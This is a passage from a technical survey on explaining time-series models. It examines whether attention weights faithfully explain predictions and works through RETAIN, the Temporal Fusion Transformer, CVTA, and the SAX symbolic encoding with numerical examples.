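Here d is the number of entries in a key. A softmax over j gives the weights αᵢⱼ, and the new vector for step i is Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ. If the keys have four entries and the products with three keys are 4, 2 and 0, dividing by √4 gives the scores 2, 1 and 0, which produce the same weights as before. Without the division, the first weight would be 0.867. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because long vectors tend to give large products, which push one weight close to one and make the gradients very small during training. In forecasting, a mask sets the scores of later steps to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

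Separate matrices produce the keys and the values, so a step can match a query perfectly and still have a value that adds nothing.

There are also far more weights to read. A heartbeat of 96 points has a table of 96 × 96 = 9,216 weights. The original transformer's encoder had six layers, each with eight "heads", which are parallel attention calculations with their own matrices. For one heartbeat, an encoder of that size would produce 48 such tables, or 442,368 weights. Vaswani and colleagues mention interpretability as a possible "side benefit" and show heads whose weights follow the structure of a sentence. But anyone who wants a single heat map has to choose a layer, a head and a row, or average over them.

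Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, examined the language model BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. They measured the length of the weighted vector that each word adds to the output, not just the weight. The markers that separate passages had very large weights, but the vectors those weights multiplied were short, so the markers added little to the output. Across these markers, weight and the length of these vectors had a rank correlation of −0.69. This is probably because an attention head's weights must sum to one even when the head finds no useful information, so the surplus goes to a marker that has little effect. A flat stretch of an ECG could receive large weights for the same reason, but a result from a language model doesn't establish that it does.

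The length of a vector doesn't show which class it supports. *HealthCAT* (2026), a transformer for wearable sensor data, therefore combines the attention weights with a score for how much each time step contributes to a particular class to form an explanation.

Different weights can also lead to the same output. In the three-step example, weights of 0, 0.444 and 0.556 would give the same logit, although the step that had the largest weight would now have none. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that infinitely many sets of weights give the same output when a sequence is longer than the number of entries in a head's value vectors. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a 96-point heartbeat would be long enough. The network computes one set of weights, but part of the pattern in a heat map may have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues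 propose subtracting that part before interpreting the rest.

### What a hidden state contains

An attention weight multiplies a hidden state, while a heat map usually colours the measurement at the same position. For example, a recurrent network with the rule hₜ = 0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ has hidden states 0, 8, 4 and 2 for the series 0, 8, 0, 0. If the fourth step has all the weight, the attention output is 2, which comes entirely from the measurement at the second step, but the heat map would highlight the fourth step, where the measurement is zero.

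Bahdanau and colleagues describe each hidden state as containing information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the nearby words. They used two recurrent networks, one running in each direction, so each state includes information from later words as well as earlier ones. In an ECG classifier of this design, a large weight just after the main spike might therefore reflect ST elevation there, or something about the spike itself.

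Networks differ in how much of the past they keep. In an LSTM, a "forget gate" sets the fraction of stored information kept at each step. If it keeps half, about 0.1% remains after ten steps, and if it keeps 99%, about 90% remains. A plot of attention weights doesn't show what the gate kept. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) traces a related problem to this gate. Gradient maps showed importance only at the last few steps, even when the useful information came earlier.

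Mixing can also make hidden states so similar that it hardly matters which of them gets the weight. If they are identical, any weights that sum to one give the same result. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the similarity between hidden states in LSTMs trained on text. They used the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them, which is 1 when all point the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets.

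Penalising similarity between hidden states during training reduced the similarity measure from 0.69 to 0.08 on film reviews, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. The penalty makes the choice of attention weights matter more, but a hidden state that differs from its neighbours may still contain information from earlier steps.

Transformers mix their inputs too. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each word's vector in BERT came from the word itself. The median was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. Attention weights therefore apply to individual inputs in the first layer but to blends of inputs by the last. Even so, a simple learned projection could still identify 93% of the words from their final vectors.

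Some common readings of attention weights are ambiguous. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) reports that a transformer simulating reactor accidents puts its largest weight on the most recent position at 94.3% of steps in the scenario it predicts best. The paper describes this as a recency bias, which could mean that the model needs only the latest state or that the vector at the latest position already summarises the earlier positions.

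*Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) also objects that attention works on learned vectors, and nothing in the training makes these correspond to concepts that experts use. *Deep-π\** (2026), a model of inflation, avoids part of this problem by computing its weights from the economic indicators. It gives a month a large weight if the month is recent or if its indicators resemble the current ones, which an economist can check directly.

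### RETAIN: contributions by visit and variable

Temporal attention weights each time step, and variable attention weights each channel. With temporal attention alone, each weight multiplies a vector that already combines all the leads of an ECG, so a doctor could see which time steps mattered but not which leads. Two well-known designs provide both kinds of attention.

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed RETAIN to predict disease from hospital records and show which entries led to the prediction. Each visit in a record is a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. RETAIN uses recurrent networks only to compute the attention weights, not the vectors that those weights multiply.

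1. A linear layer turns the codes of visit j into a vector, vⱼ = E xⱼ. No other visit affects this vector.
2. A recurrent network reads the visits from the latest to the earliest and scores each one. A softmax turns the scores into weights αⱼ.
3. A second recurrent network, reading in the same order, produces a vector βⱼ for each visit, with entries between −1 and 1.
4. The model computes c = Σⱼ αⱼ (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
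5. The logit is w · c + b.

Choi and colleagues call β variable-level attention, although its entries can be negative and needn't sum to one. Their networks read the visits in reverse order, partly because doctors tend to start from a patient's recent history. Reading in reverse also lets later visits change the weight of an old one. If the networks read forwards, the first visit would get the same score whatever happened afterwards.

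Since everything after the attention is linear, the logit splits exactly into one contribution for each code k in each visit j:

contribution = αⱼ × w · (βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ) × xⱼₖ

Eₖ is the column of E for code k. Suppose the vectors have a single entry and w is 1. An early visit with α = 0.2 and β = 0.5 records a skin disorder with Eₖ = 1, which contributes 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. A recent visit with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5 records a heart rhythm disorder with Eₖ = 3 and a valve disease with Eₖ = 2, which contribute 1.2 and 0.8. The three contributions add up to 2.1, and adding b gives the logit.

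The data came from the health provider Sutter Health and covered 263,683 patients and 14.4 million visits. Choi and colleagues predicted heart failure from the codes recorded in the 18 months before diagnosis for 3,884 patients, with 28,903 others as controls. RETAIN ranked patients by risk as well as an ordinary recurrent network did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.871 for both. This area is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen control.

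Choi and colleagues examined the explanation for one patient. Skin problems in the early visits contributed little to the prediction, and heart problems in the recent visits contributed most. That is plausible, but a single patient is only an illustration. Reversing the order of the visits lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 9.0%, so the model used the order. Adding two heart drugs to the original record lowered the predicted risk to 21.7%. Choi and colleagues take this to suggest that proper medication can lower a patient's risk, but changing the codes in a record only shows how the model responds to them.

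Adding the drugs to the input lowered the contributions of the rhythm disorder and the valve disease in the last visit, because α and β depend on the whole record. Subtracting a code's contribution from the logit therefore doesn't give the prediction without that code. RETAIN splits the logit exactly into contributions from each code, but the two recurrent networks that compute α and β remain black boxes.

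The result is easy to read largely because each medical code has a name and an average visit has only three codes. On a raw ECG, the same formula would give a contribution for the voltage at every time point, producing another heat map. Any point at the mean of a z-normalised series would contribute zero, as it does with integrated gradients and a zero baseline.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

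Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, designed a network that forecasts several future steps at once. Its inputs are fixed facts such as a store's number, past measurements, and things known in advance such as holidays. Each kind of input has its own variable-selection network. For the past inputs, the weights at time t are

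s = softmax( G(all variables at time t, fixed facts) )

and the network combines the variables as

zₜ = Σⱼ sⱼ gⱼ(variable j at time t)

where G and each gⱼ are small nonlinear networks. An LSTM then processes the combined vectors in order, and a self-attention layer works on the result.

In an ordinary transformer, each head has its own values, so averaging the weights of several heads doesn't correspond to any step in the calculation. The Temporal Fusion Transformer gives all m heads the same values:

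output = [ (1/m) Σₕ Aₕ ] V W

Aₕ is the table of weights of head h, V holds the vectors from the previous layer, and W is the shared value matrix. If two heads assign weights of 0.8 and 0.4 to the same time step, the effect is the same as one head assigning it 0.6. Lim and colleagues also use only one attention layer, so each forecast has a single table to read.

The network was trained on four datasets and its attention weights were summarised over each test set, so the explanation is global, whereas RETAIN's is local.

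| Data | Past input and forecast | Past variable with the largest median weight | Average attention over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use of 370 customers | 168 hours, next 24 hours | Hour of day, 0.462 | Daily peaks |
| Traffic on 440 freeways | 168 hours, next 24 hours | Road occupancy, 0.473 | Daily peaks |
| Grocery sales | 90 days, next 30 days | Sales, 0.324 | Weak weekly peaks, more weight on the last few days |
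| Volatility of 31 stock indices | 252 trading days, next 5 | Volatility, 0.647 | Roughly even |

These patterns are sensible, and a developer could use them to spot a forecasting model that ignores an obvious daily cycle. Some of the weights are less informative than they look. In the electricity data, the customer's identity has a weight of 1.000 because it is the only fixed input, and a softmax over one input always gives 1, even if the input is useless. In the grocery data, the day of the week has a median weight of 0.007 among the past inputs, yet the attention over time has weekly peaks. The network presumably gets the weekly rhythm from past sales, so a variable can have a low weight even when the information in it matters.

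The difference between weight and contribution also applies to variables. Each selection weight multiplies the output of its variable's network gⱼ, so a variable with a small weight and a large output can contribute more than the others.

The attention weights describe only part of the path to the forecast. The LSTM has already mixed neighbouring time steps, and a separate connection lets its output bypass the attention layer. Lim and colleagues tested the importance of the parts by replacing them one at a time. The LSTM and the attention layer mattered most, and replacing them raised the loss for the 90th-percentile forecast by more than 6% on average. A map of the attention weights therefore leaves out the LSTM, one of the two most important parts of the model.

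They also used attention to detect unusual periods. For each day they compared the current weights p with the average weights q:

distance = √(1 − Σⱼ √(pⱼ qⱼ))

If the average weights on two time steps are 0.5 and 0.5 and today's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the distance between them is 0.32, just above the threshold of 0.3. For the S&P 500, this distance rose in volatile periods such as the 2008 financial crisis. The weights were even in calm periods and concentrated on sharp changes in volatile ones. This shows that the network computes differently in a crisis. However, the analysis used training data from 2001 to 2015, and the network receives volatility as an input, so the result isn't evidence that the weights could reveal a crisis that wasn't already visible in the volatility figures.

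Other researchers also treat the variable weights as a measure of importance, including Hertel and colleagues, who compare the Temporal Fusion Transformer with their own forecasting model. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025), a study of river flow prediction, reports that precipitation has the most weight and ranks Daymet first among three sources of precipitation data, ahead of Maurer and NLDAS. But all three describe the same rain, and the softmax divides the weight among them. Where they agree, weight could shift from one to another with little effect on the forecast, so the ranking may reflect the quality of the data or just the random starting point of the training. Training the network several times from different starting points would help to tell which.

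## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

A heat map of attention weights can mislead, but we can't calculate how often this happens in trained networks. Three papers from 2019 reported experiments on this question using text, and researchers still use the same tests for time series.

### Jain and Wallace's two tests

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, named two conditions that attention weights should meet if they faithfully explain a prediction. The weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They mainly tested a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text forwards and backwards, with an attention layer on top. For comparison, they trained a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours.

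"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the LSTM, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For the simpler network, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

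A long text contains many irrelevant words, and their more or less random order in the importance rankings could lower τ. Jain and Wallace concede this, but note that the same noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and a second measure, leaving out one word at a time. Those two usually agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. The attention weights could still pick out the top few words correctly.

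Gradients may also not be the right standard for judging attention. Gradients and leaving out one input both give zero to a peak that another peak can replace, so attention that highlights both peaks would count as wrong. In later work cited by Lopardo and colleagues, Neely and colleagues (2021) argue that agreement between explanation methods shouldn't serve as a test unless the correct answer is known.

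For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They found very different alternatives for many texts. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", with the same output. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

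The clearest exception was a classifier for detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When it had predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those summaries are almost enough to identify diabetes, so it matters which words receive the weight.

### Removing the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states that enter the attention layer, not whether a hidden state still represents the word at its position. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the final layer. The classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

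Removing the hidden state with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights were usually close. But many of the changes were tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4. For 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the class predicted by the main model, which usually attends over ten or fewer sentences. One reason may be that several sentences in a text can each be enough to identify its topic.

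Serrano and Smith then removed hidden states one at a time until the predicted class changed. If a ranking puts the most important states first, few removals should be enough. Ranking by attention weight often took fewer removals than a random order, but it did worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. For every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before the attention layer), the gradient ranking did better on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

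The number of removals needed to change the class depended strongly on the type of encoder. It took far fewer with a convolutional encoder, which mixes only neighbouring words, than with a recurrent one. It took fewer still without any encoder, and attention weights were then about as good a guide as gradients, or better. Jain and Wallace's results with a simpler network are consistent with this. A recurrent encoder seems to spread the evidence over many hidden states, so that no single one matters much. Most older attention-based time series classifiers use a recurrent encoder.

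These experiments covered only text classification and the last attention layer, and did not include the self-attention used in transformers.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead searched for new weights separately for each text, without using these parameters, so they did not show that any network would produce them. An average film review in their data has 179 words, and the output is a single number, so other weights can be expected to fit. Even the three-step example above has a second set of weights that gives the same logit. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that an attention map can be one explanation among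 several.

They ran four tests of their own on the same binary classification tasks.

1. They fixed all the weights at equal values and trained the network again. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best, fell by less than 0.01. A network that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything, so they dropped both datasets. One of them had produced the lowest τ in Jain and Wallace's comparison.
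2. They trained eight networks from different random starting points. For short sentences from film reviews, the weights hardly changed. For patients without diabetes they varied widely, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives less remarkable there.
3. They took the weights of the trained LSTM and imposed them on a simple network that sees each word separately.
4. They trained an "adversary", a complete network rewarded for copying the original's predictions while using different attention weights. It had to find one set of parameters that worked for all the texts.

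For each of the four remaining datasets, an adversary had attention weights clearly different from the original model's, but about the same F1 score. The table shows F1 scores for somewhat more extreme adversaries, and the results of imposing weights on the simple network.

| Task | Original LSTM | Adversary | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
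|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film sentences | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights always improved the simple network's performance, and they improved it more than weights the network learned itself. They therefore carry information about which words matter for the label. This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Jain and Wallace's title, "Attention is not Explanation".

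But attention weights can help a second network without describing how the first one works. On film reviews, the adversary classified as well as the original, although its weights made the simple network less accurate. The adversary must have got its accuracy from its hidden states, and a person looking at its heat map would have learned little about how it worked. Ordinary training usually seems to produce better weights, but the design of an attention layer doesn't ensure this.

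Wiegreffe and Pinter's results therefore weaken the first paper's evidence more than its warning. They show that changing the weights separately for each text exaggerates how easily the weights can vary. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also say that the adversaries should concern anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention. They argue that if a plausible account is enough, the existence of alternatives is no objection, and people should judge how convincing the account is.

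### When the choice of where to look gives away the label

The highlighted parts of an attention map may not contain the information behind the prediction, although someone reading the map assumes they do. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) describe one way this can happen, which they call a combinatorial shortcut. Suppose a network highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The layers after the attention only need to check which end is highlighted, so the network may be very accurate even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with the answer. An ECG classifier could do the same with the first and last time points of a trace.

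Bai and colleagues tested whether networks do this. Their network computed the weights from a whole film review, but could place them only on the first five words and on four filler tokens, "A" to "D", which were the same in every review. The fillers contain no information, so they should get little weight. With a simple sum after the attention layer, the fillers received 68.3% of the weight in positive reviews, nearly all of it on "A", and 93.5% in negative reviews, mostly on "B", "C" and "D". With a more complex network after the attention layer, they received 17.0% in positive reviews and 85.2% in negative reviews.

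The experiment's design favors the shortcut, because the part that computes the weights processes the whole review but can pass on only five of its words. The experiment shows that training can find such a code, but not how common these codes are in ordinary networks.

Bai and colleagues tested two remedies. One is to train the later layers with random attention weights, freeze them, and only then train the attention layer. The later layers never see a pattern of weights that predicts the label, so they can't learn to read one. The other remedy gives each training example an importance of

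P(label) / P(label | attention weights)

If half of all texts are positive, but 90% of texts with the first word highlighted are positive, then a positive text with this highlighting gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a negative one gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. After this weighting, the highlighting no longer predicts the label.

With the simple sum, this second method reduced the fillers' share to 6.5% for positive reviews and 6.7% for negative ones. With the more complex network, the fillers kept about 20%, but this share was almost the same for both classes, so it no longer revealed the class. A practical drawback of random weights is that the later layers must learn from a huge number of mostly useless combinations.

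### What gradients and LIME add

In 2024 Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas that relate attention weights to gradients and LIME in a transformer with a single layer. With one attention head, the gradient for the token at position t is

αₜ Wᵥᵀw + (αₜ / √d) × (w · vₜ − f) × Wₖᵀq

Here αₜ is the attention weight, vₜ the value vector, w the final layer and f the network's output. Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce values and keys, q is the query used for classification, and d is the number of entries in a key. The first term is the effect of changing the token's value vector, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention the token receives. The second term depends on whether the token's unweighted contribution, w · vₜ, is above or below the current output.

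The three-step series from before shows what the second term measures. Raising the first step's attention score slightly would take weight from the second step, which counts against the class, so the logit would rise at a rate of 0.29 even though the first step contributes only 0.067. Raising the second step's score would lower the logit at a rate of 0.41.

Both terms contain αₜ, which may explain some of the correlation between weights and gradients. For LIME, the approximate coefficient in a long text is

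1.5 × (αₜ w · vₜ − αₕ w · vₕ)

where h stands for the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. If the final layer ignores a word's value vector, so that w · vₜ is zero, the word's attention weight has no influence on its LIME score, however large the weight is. LIME's score also depends on the placeholder, which is the familiar problem of choosing a baseline.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights alone. Their formulas support this for a model with one attention layer, where the post-hoc methods, unlike the attention map, include the final layer. They warn that the results may not hold for deeper networks.

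For deeper transformers, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists two methods that have become standard. Attention rollout averages each layer's table of attention weights with a table in which every position attends only to itself, then multiplies the results across layers. Because it uses only attention weights, it can't show that a time step counts against a class. Relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through the attention and other layers, keeping the total constant at each layer. Both methods are applied to a trained model, so a transformer user who adopts them has returned to post-hoc explanation.

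### An electricity forecast and its attention peak

Until recently, few comparable tests used time series. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) trained PatchTST, a transformer that cuts a series into short patches, on artificial data where the next event depended on the most recent one. The network didn't learn this rule or attend to the patches with events, so its attention map may have correctly shown how it made its predictions.

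In *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026) studied a network that successfully forecasts electricity demand in Panama for the next 24 hours. The network turns the previous 168 hours of demand into an image and summarises it as one vector. That vector then attends to 24 tokens, one for each hour ahead, which contain weather and calendar data. An operator who saw a large attention weight on the 3 p.m. token might conclude that the network predicts peak demand at that hour.

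To test this reading, they compared the hour with the most attention, averaged over the heads, with the hour when demand peaked on each day of January 2019.

| Source of the peak hour | Median error | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| The network's forecast | 0 hours | 51.6% |
| Same hour as a week earlier | 0 hours | 51.6% |
| Largest attention weight | 5 hours | 0% |

The forecast peak was closer to the real peak than the attention peak was on 27 days, further away on two, and equally close on two. A flat attention curve can have its highest point almost anywhere, so Akamatsu and Yamanaka also added up the attention weight within an hour of the real and forecast peaks. The total was 1.16 times what equal weights would give around the real peak and 1.11 times around the forecast peak, so there was almost no concentration at either.

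Although the attention weights didn't mark the peak, they were far from random. Their profile was stable across days, with an average correlation of 0.83 between each day's profile and the mean profile. It also responded to the weather, becoming nearly flat when Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the 12 weather variables with their averages from the training data.

They repeated the analysis on 30 of the days with three networks trained from different random starting points. All three forecasts had a median peak error of zero, while the attention peaks missed by a median of 4.5, 6.0 and 1.0 hours. In every run the forecast was closer on at least 22 days and the attention peak on only two. The forecast's advantage was consistent across the three runs, but its size varied considerably. A researcher who had trained only the third network might have concluded that attention marks the peak reasonably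 well.

This may not be a fair test of attention, because the 24 tokens contain weather and calendar data, not demand, and the network uses a single summary of them to forecast all 24 hours. Hot weather at noon could be the best clue to an evening peak. Akamatsu and Yamanaka agree, and conclude only that the weights are not evidence of where the forecast peak is. They suggest that the network uses attention to bring in information about future conditions, but haven't established this. Replacing the weather data changed the weights, but this doesn't show how much the weights affect the forecast. The study also covers only one dataset and an unusual design.

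Their result complicates a common way of supporting attention maps, which is to show that a pattern recurs. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* checks each general claim about its transformer's attention over 42 accident scenarios, and finds more weight on recent time steps in all of them. This is a sensible guard against reading too much into a single map. But the electricity network's profile was also consistent, and that didn't make the obvious reading of it correct.

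### Masking the most attended variables

*CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) provides the best recent evidence in favour of attention. Its model forecasts the next measurement of each variable recorded for a hospital patient, such as lactate or heart rate. For each variable, it keeps only the last value, the time since that measurement and the latest rate of change. One attention calculation combines the values of different variables, and another combines their rates of change.

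Joshi and Hauskrecht followed Serrano and Smith in setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero and rescaling the others. On Physionet, a dataset with 37 variables, this raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95% interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), to roughly 19 times its original value of about 0.0023. Doing the same to the three least attended variables changed the error by only about −0.00001.

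The test shows that this network's accuracy depends on the variables it weights heavily. Serrano and Smith could not show this kind of dependence for most of their texts. CVTA's design probably contributes to the difference, because each attention weight multiplies a vector that comes from one variable, with no encoder mixing in the others first.

Joshi and Hauskrecht's test doesn't establish that attention ranks the variables correctly. The result for the bottom three was almost inevitable, because removing a variable with a weight near zero can hardly affect a weighted sum. They report no comparison with removing three random variables, or the top three ranked by gradient. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, attention did well compared with random choices but worse than gradients.

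Rescaling complicates the result too. In one creatinine forecast that Joshi and Hauskrecht describe, the three largest weights are 0.839, 0.039 and 0.032. Setting them to zero leaves a total of 0.090, so rescaling multiplies every other weight by about eleven. Such a combination of weights may never have occurred in training, which could account for some of the extra error. The increase in error also varied widely. It was about 130-fold for oxygen saturation but less than 50% for ALT, a liver enzyme.

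Doctors are also limited in what they can learn from CVTA's weights because, according to the model's equations, the weights don't depend on the measured values. They depend only on which variable the model is forecasting, how far ahead, and when staff last measured each of the other variables. Two patients tested at the same times therefore get identical weights, even if their results are very different.

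Joshi and Hauskrecht discuss a patient with dangerously high lactate, for whom bicarbonate had the largest weight, 0.221. They connect this with how blood buffers acid. Bicarbonate may well help to predict lactate in general, but the weight can't reflect this patient's high lactate, except indirectly, if staff test very ill patients more often. Masking can't reveal this problem, because a weight can be important to the output even if the doctor misinterprets it.

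### Which designs deserve the name

Jain and Wallace saw more promise in hard attention, which selects a few inputs and discards the rest. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting model built on a similar principle. The model removes each channel's mean, scale and usual daily or weekly pattern, cuts what remains into patches, and opens or closes a gate for each patch. A second network forecasts from the open patches, and the model then restores what it removed. It therefore treats a closed patch as having followed the usual pattern, which is a more natural baseline than a raw zero.

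Zheng and colleagues report that their model matches the accuracy of leading black boxes using only 14% to 20% of the observations. They also found that the built-in explanations of existing interpretable forecasters had low faithfulness. In their own model, a closed patch can still have some influence through the mean and scale, which the model exposes, and through the gates, because the network that sets them takes the whole window or channel as input. The pattern of open gates could therefore carry information about the closed patches, as in Bai and colleagues' shortcut.

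All these models are ante-hoc in the loose sense that their weights or gates are part of the calculation. Meeting this definition guarantees very little, though, since Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models also meet it.

In the strict sense, explaining a prediction requires that a person can follow how the inputs become the output. Attention over a recurrent encoder doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a transformer with several layers, because the weights apply to vectors that mix inputs in ways a person can't follow. The claim that a large weight marks an important input has better support when each weighted vector comes from one input, as in Jain and Wallace's simple network, Serrano and Smith's models without an encoder, and CVTA. Even in these models, a reader needs to know each input's contribution as well as its weight.

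RETAIN, the hospital-records model described earlier, gives each input's contribution to the prediction and comes closest to being ante-hoc in the strict sense, but the networks that choose its weights are black boxes. Hard gates limit which observations a forecast could have used, but they don't show what the network did with them. None of these designs is strictly ante-hoc as a whole, although each has a part that is.

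## Turning a series into words with SAX and classifying by them

The attention models all have an unreadable network between the measurements and the label. SAX instead simplifies the series into a string of letters, which can then be classified with arithmetic that a person could do by hand. Lin, Keogh and colleagues (2003) introduced SAX in *A Symbolic Representation of Time Series, with Implications for Streaming Algorithms* for a different purpose. They wanted to search large collections of series using tools, many from research on text and DNA, that need discrete symbols.

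### From numbers to letters

The user chooses the number of segments and the number of letters. SAX then works in four steps.

1. Z-normalise the series.
2. Cut it into segments of equal length and replace each segment with its average.
3. Divide the area under the normal curve, the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, into equal bands, one per letter.
4. Give each average the letter of the band it falls in, starting with "a" for the lowest.

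For example, SAX can encode the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 with four segments and four letters. The series has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.45. For four letters, the breakpoints between the bands are −0.67, 0 and 0.67.

| Segment | Raw values | Z-normalised values | Average | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 | −0.82, 0 | −0.41 | b |
| 2 | 6, 8 | 0.82, 1.63 | 1.22 | d |
| 3 | 6, 4 | 0.82, 0 | 0.41 | c |
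| 4 | 2, 0 | −0.82, −1.63 | −1.22 | a |

The word is "bdca". Anyone who knows the breakpoints can read it as a series that starts a little below its mean, climbs to a peak and then falls to its lowest level.

The length of a series needn't be a multiple of the number of segments. With ten points and three segments, one third of the fourth point counts towards the first segment and two thirds towards the second.

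### Comparing two words

In the fuller account of the method, Lin, Keogh and colleagues (2007), in *Experiencing SAX*, define a distance between two words of w letters that stand for series of n points:

distance = √(n/w) × √( Σᵢ gapᵢ² )

The gap at position i is the space between the bands of the two letters there. It is zero if the letters are the same or neighbours in the alphabet. With four letters, the gap is 0.67 between "a" and "c" or between "b" and "d", and 1.34 between "a" and "d".

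Turning the example upside down gives 6, 4, 2, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and the word "cabd". The gaps between its letters and those of "bdca" are 0, 1.34, 0 and 1.34, so the distance between the words is √2 × √(1.34² + 1.34²) = 2.68. The Euclidean distance between the two z-normalised series (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 5.66.

Lin and colleagues prove that the distance between words never exceeds the Euclidean distance. Averaging cannot increase the distance, because it removes the differences within each segment. Replacing the averages with letters cannot increase it either, because two averages are at least as far apart as the nearest edges of their bands.

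This guarantee makes searching faster without changing the result. Suppose a program is looking for the closest match to a heartbeat in an archive too large for the computer's memory, and the best match so far is at a distance of 2. If another heartbeat's word is 2.68 away, the heartbeat itself must be at least that far away, so the program can skip it without reading it from the disk. The Fast Shapelets method uses SAX to speed up the search for shapelets.

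The guarantee only works in one direction, because series that differ can still have words at distance zero. Delaying the example by one step gives 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 6, 4, 2 and the word "acdb". Every letter has changed, but only to an adjacent letter of the alphabet, so the distance between the words is zero even though the series are 2.31 apart. The classifiers described below look for exact matches instead of using this distance, so they treat "bdca" and "acdb" as different words.

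### What the letters leave out

A segment's average doesn't show whether the series rises or falls within it. The series 4, 2, 8, 6, 4, 6, 0, 2 zigzags where the example rises and falls smoothly, but its segments have the same averages, so it also becomes "bdca". In an ECG, a segment over the ST part of the beat could get the same letter whether the trace sloped up or down. *A Novel Trend Symbolic Aggregate Approximation for Time Series* (2019) adds a measure of trend to each segment. The resulting distance still never exceeds the Euclidean distance and is at least as close to it as the SAX distance is.

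Z-normalisation discards the absolute level and can turn noise into a pattern. Lin and colleagues give the example of a stretch with 31 zeros and one value of 0.0001, where normalisation enlarges the nonzero value to more than 5. They avoid this by giving every segment the middle letter if the stretch's standard deviation is below a threshold.

The bands are equally likely only if the data follow a normal distribution. Lin and colleagues plotted values from eight datasets and found them close to normal. They note that searches on other data are slightly less efficient but still correct. In *Distribution Agnostic Symbolic Representations for Time Series Dimensionality Reduction* (2021), Bountrogiannis, Tzagkarakis and Tsakalides call the assumptions of normal data and equally likely letters restrictive, and fit the bands to the data instead. Even normal data don't produce equally frequent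 letters, because averages vary less than single values. If a series is pure noise and each segment has eight points, "a" and "d" together appear in about 6% of segments instead of half.

The word also depends on the user's choices. All the words in this table describe the same eight numbers.

| Segments | Letters in the alphabet | Word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | cb |
| 4 | 3 | bcba |
| 4 | 4 | bdca |
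| 4 | 6 | cfda |
| 8 | 4 | acdddcaa |

With two segments, the peak disappears and only a slight fall remains. Lin and colleagues recommend five to eight letters, based on how closely the word distance approached the Euclidean distance across 50 datasets. This criterion suits search, but it doesn't measure how easily a person can read the words.

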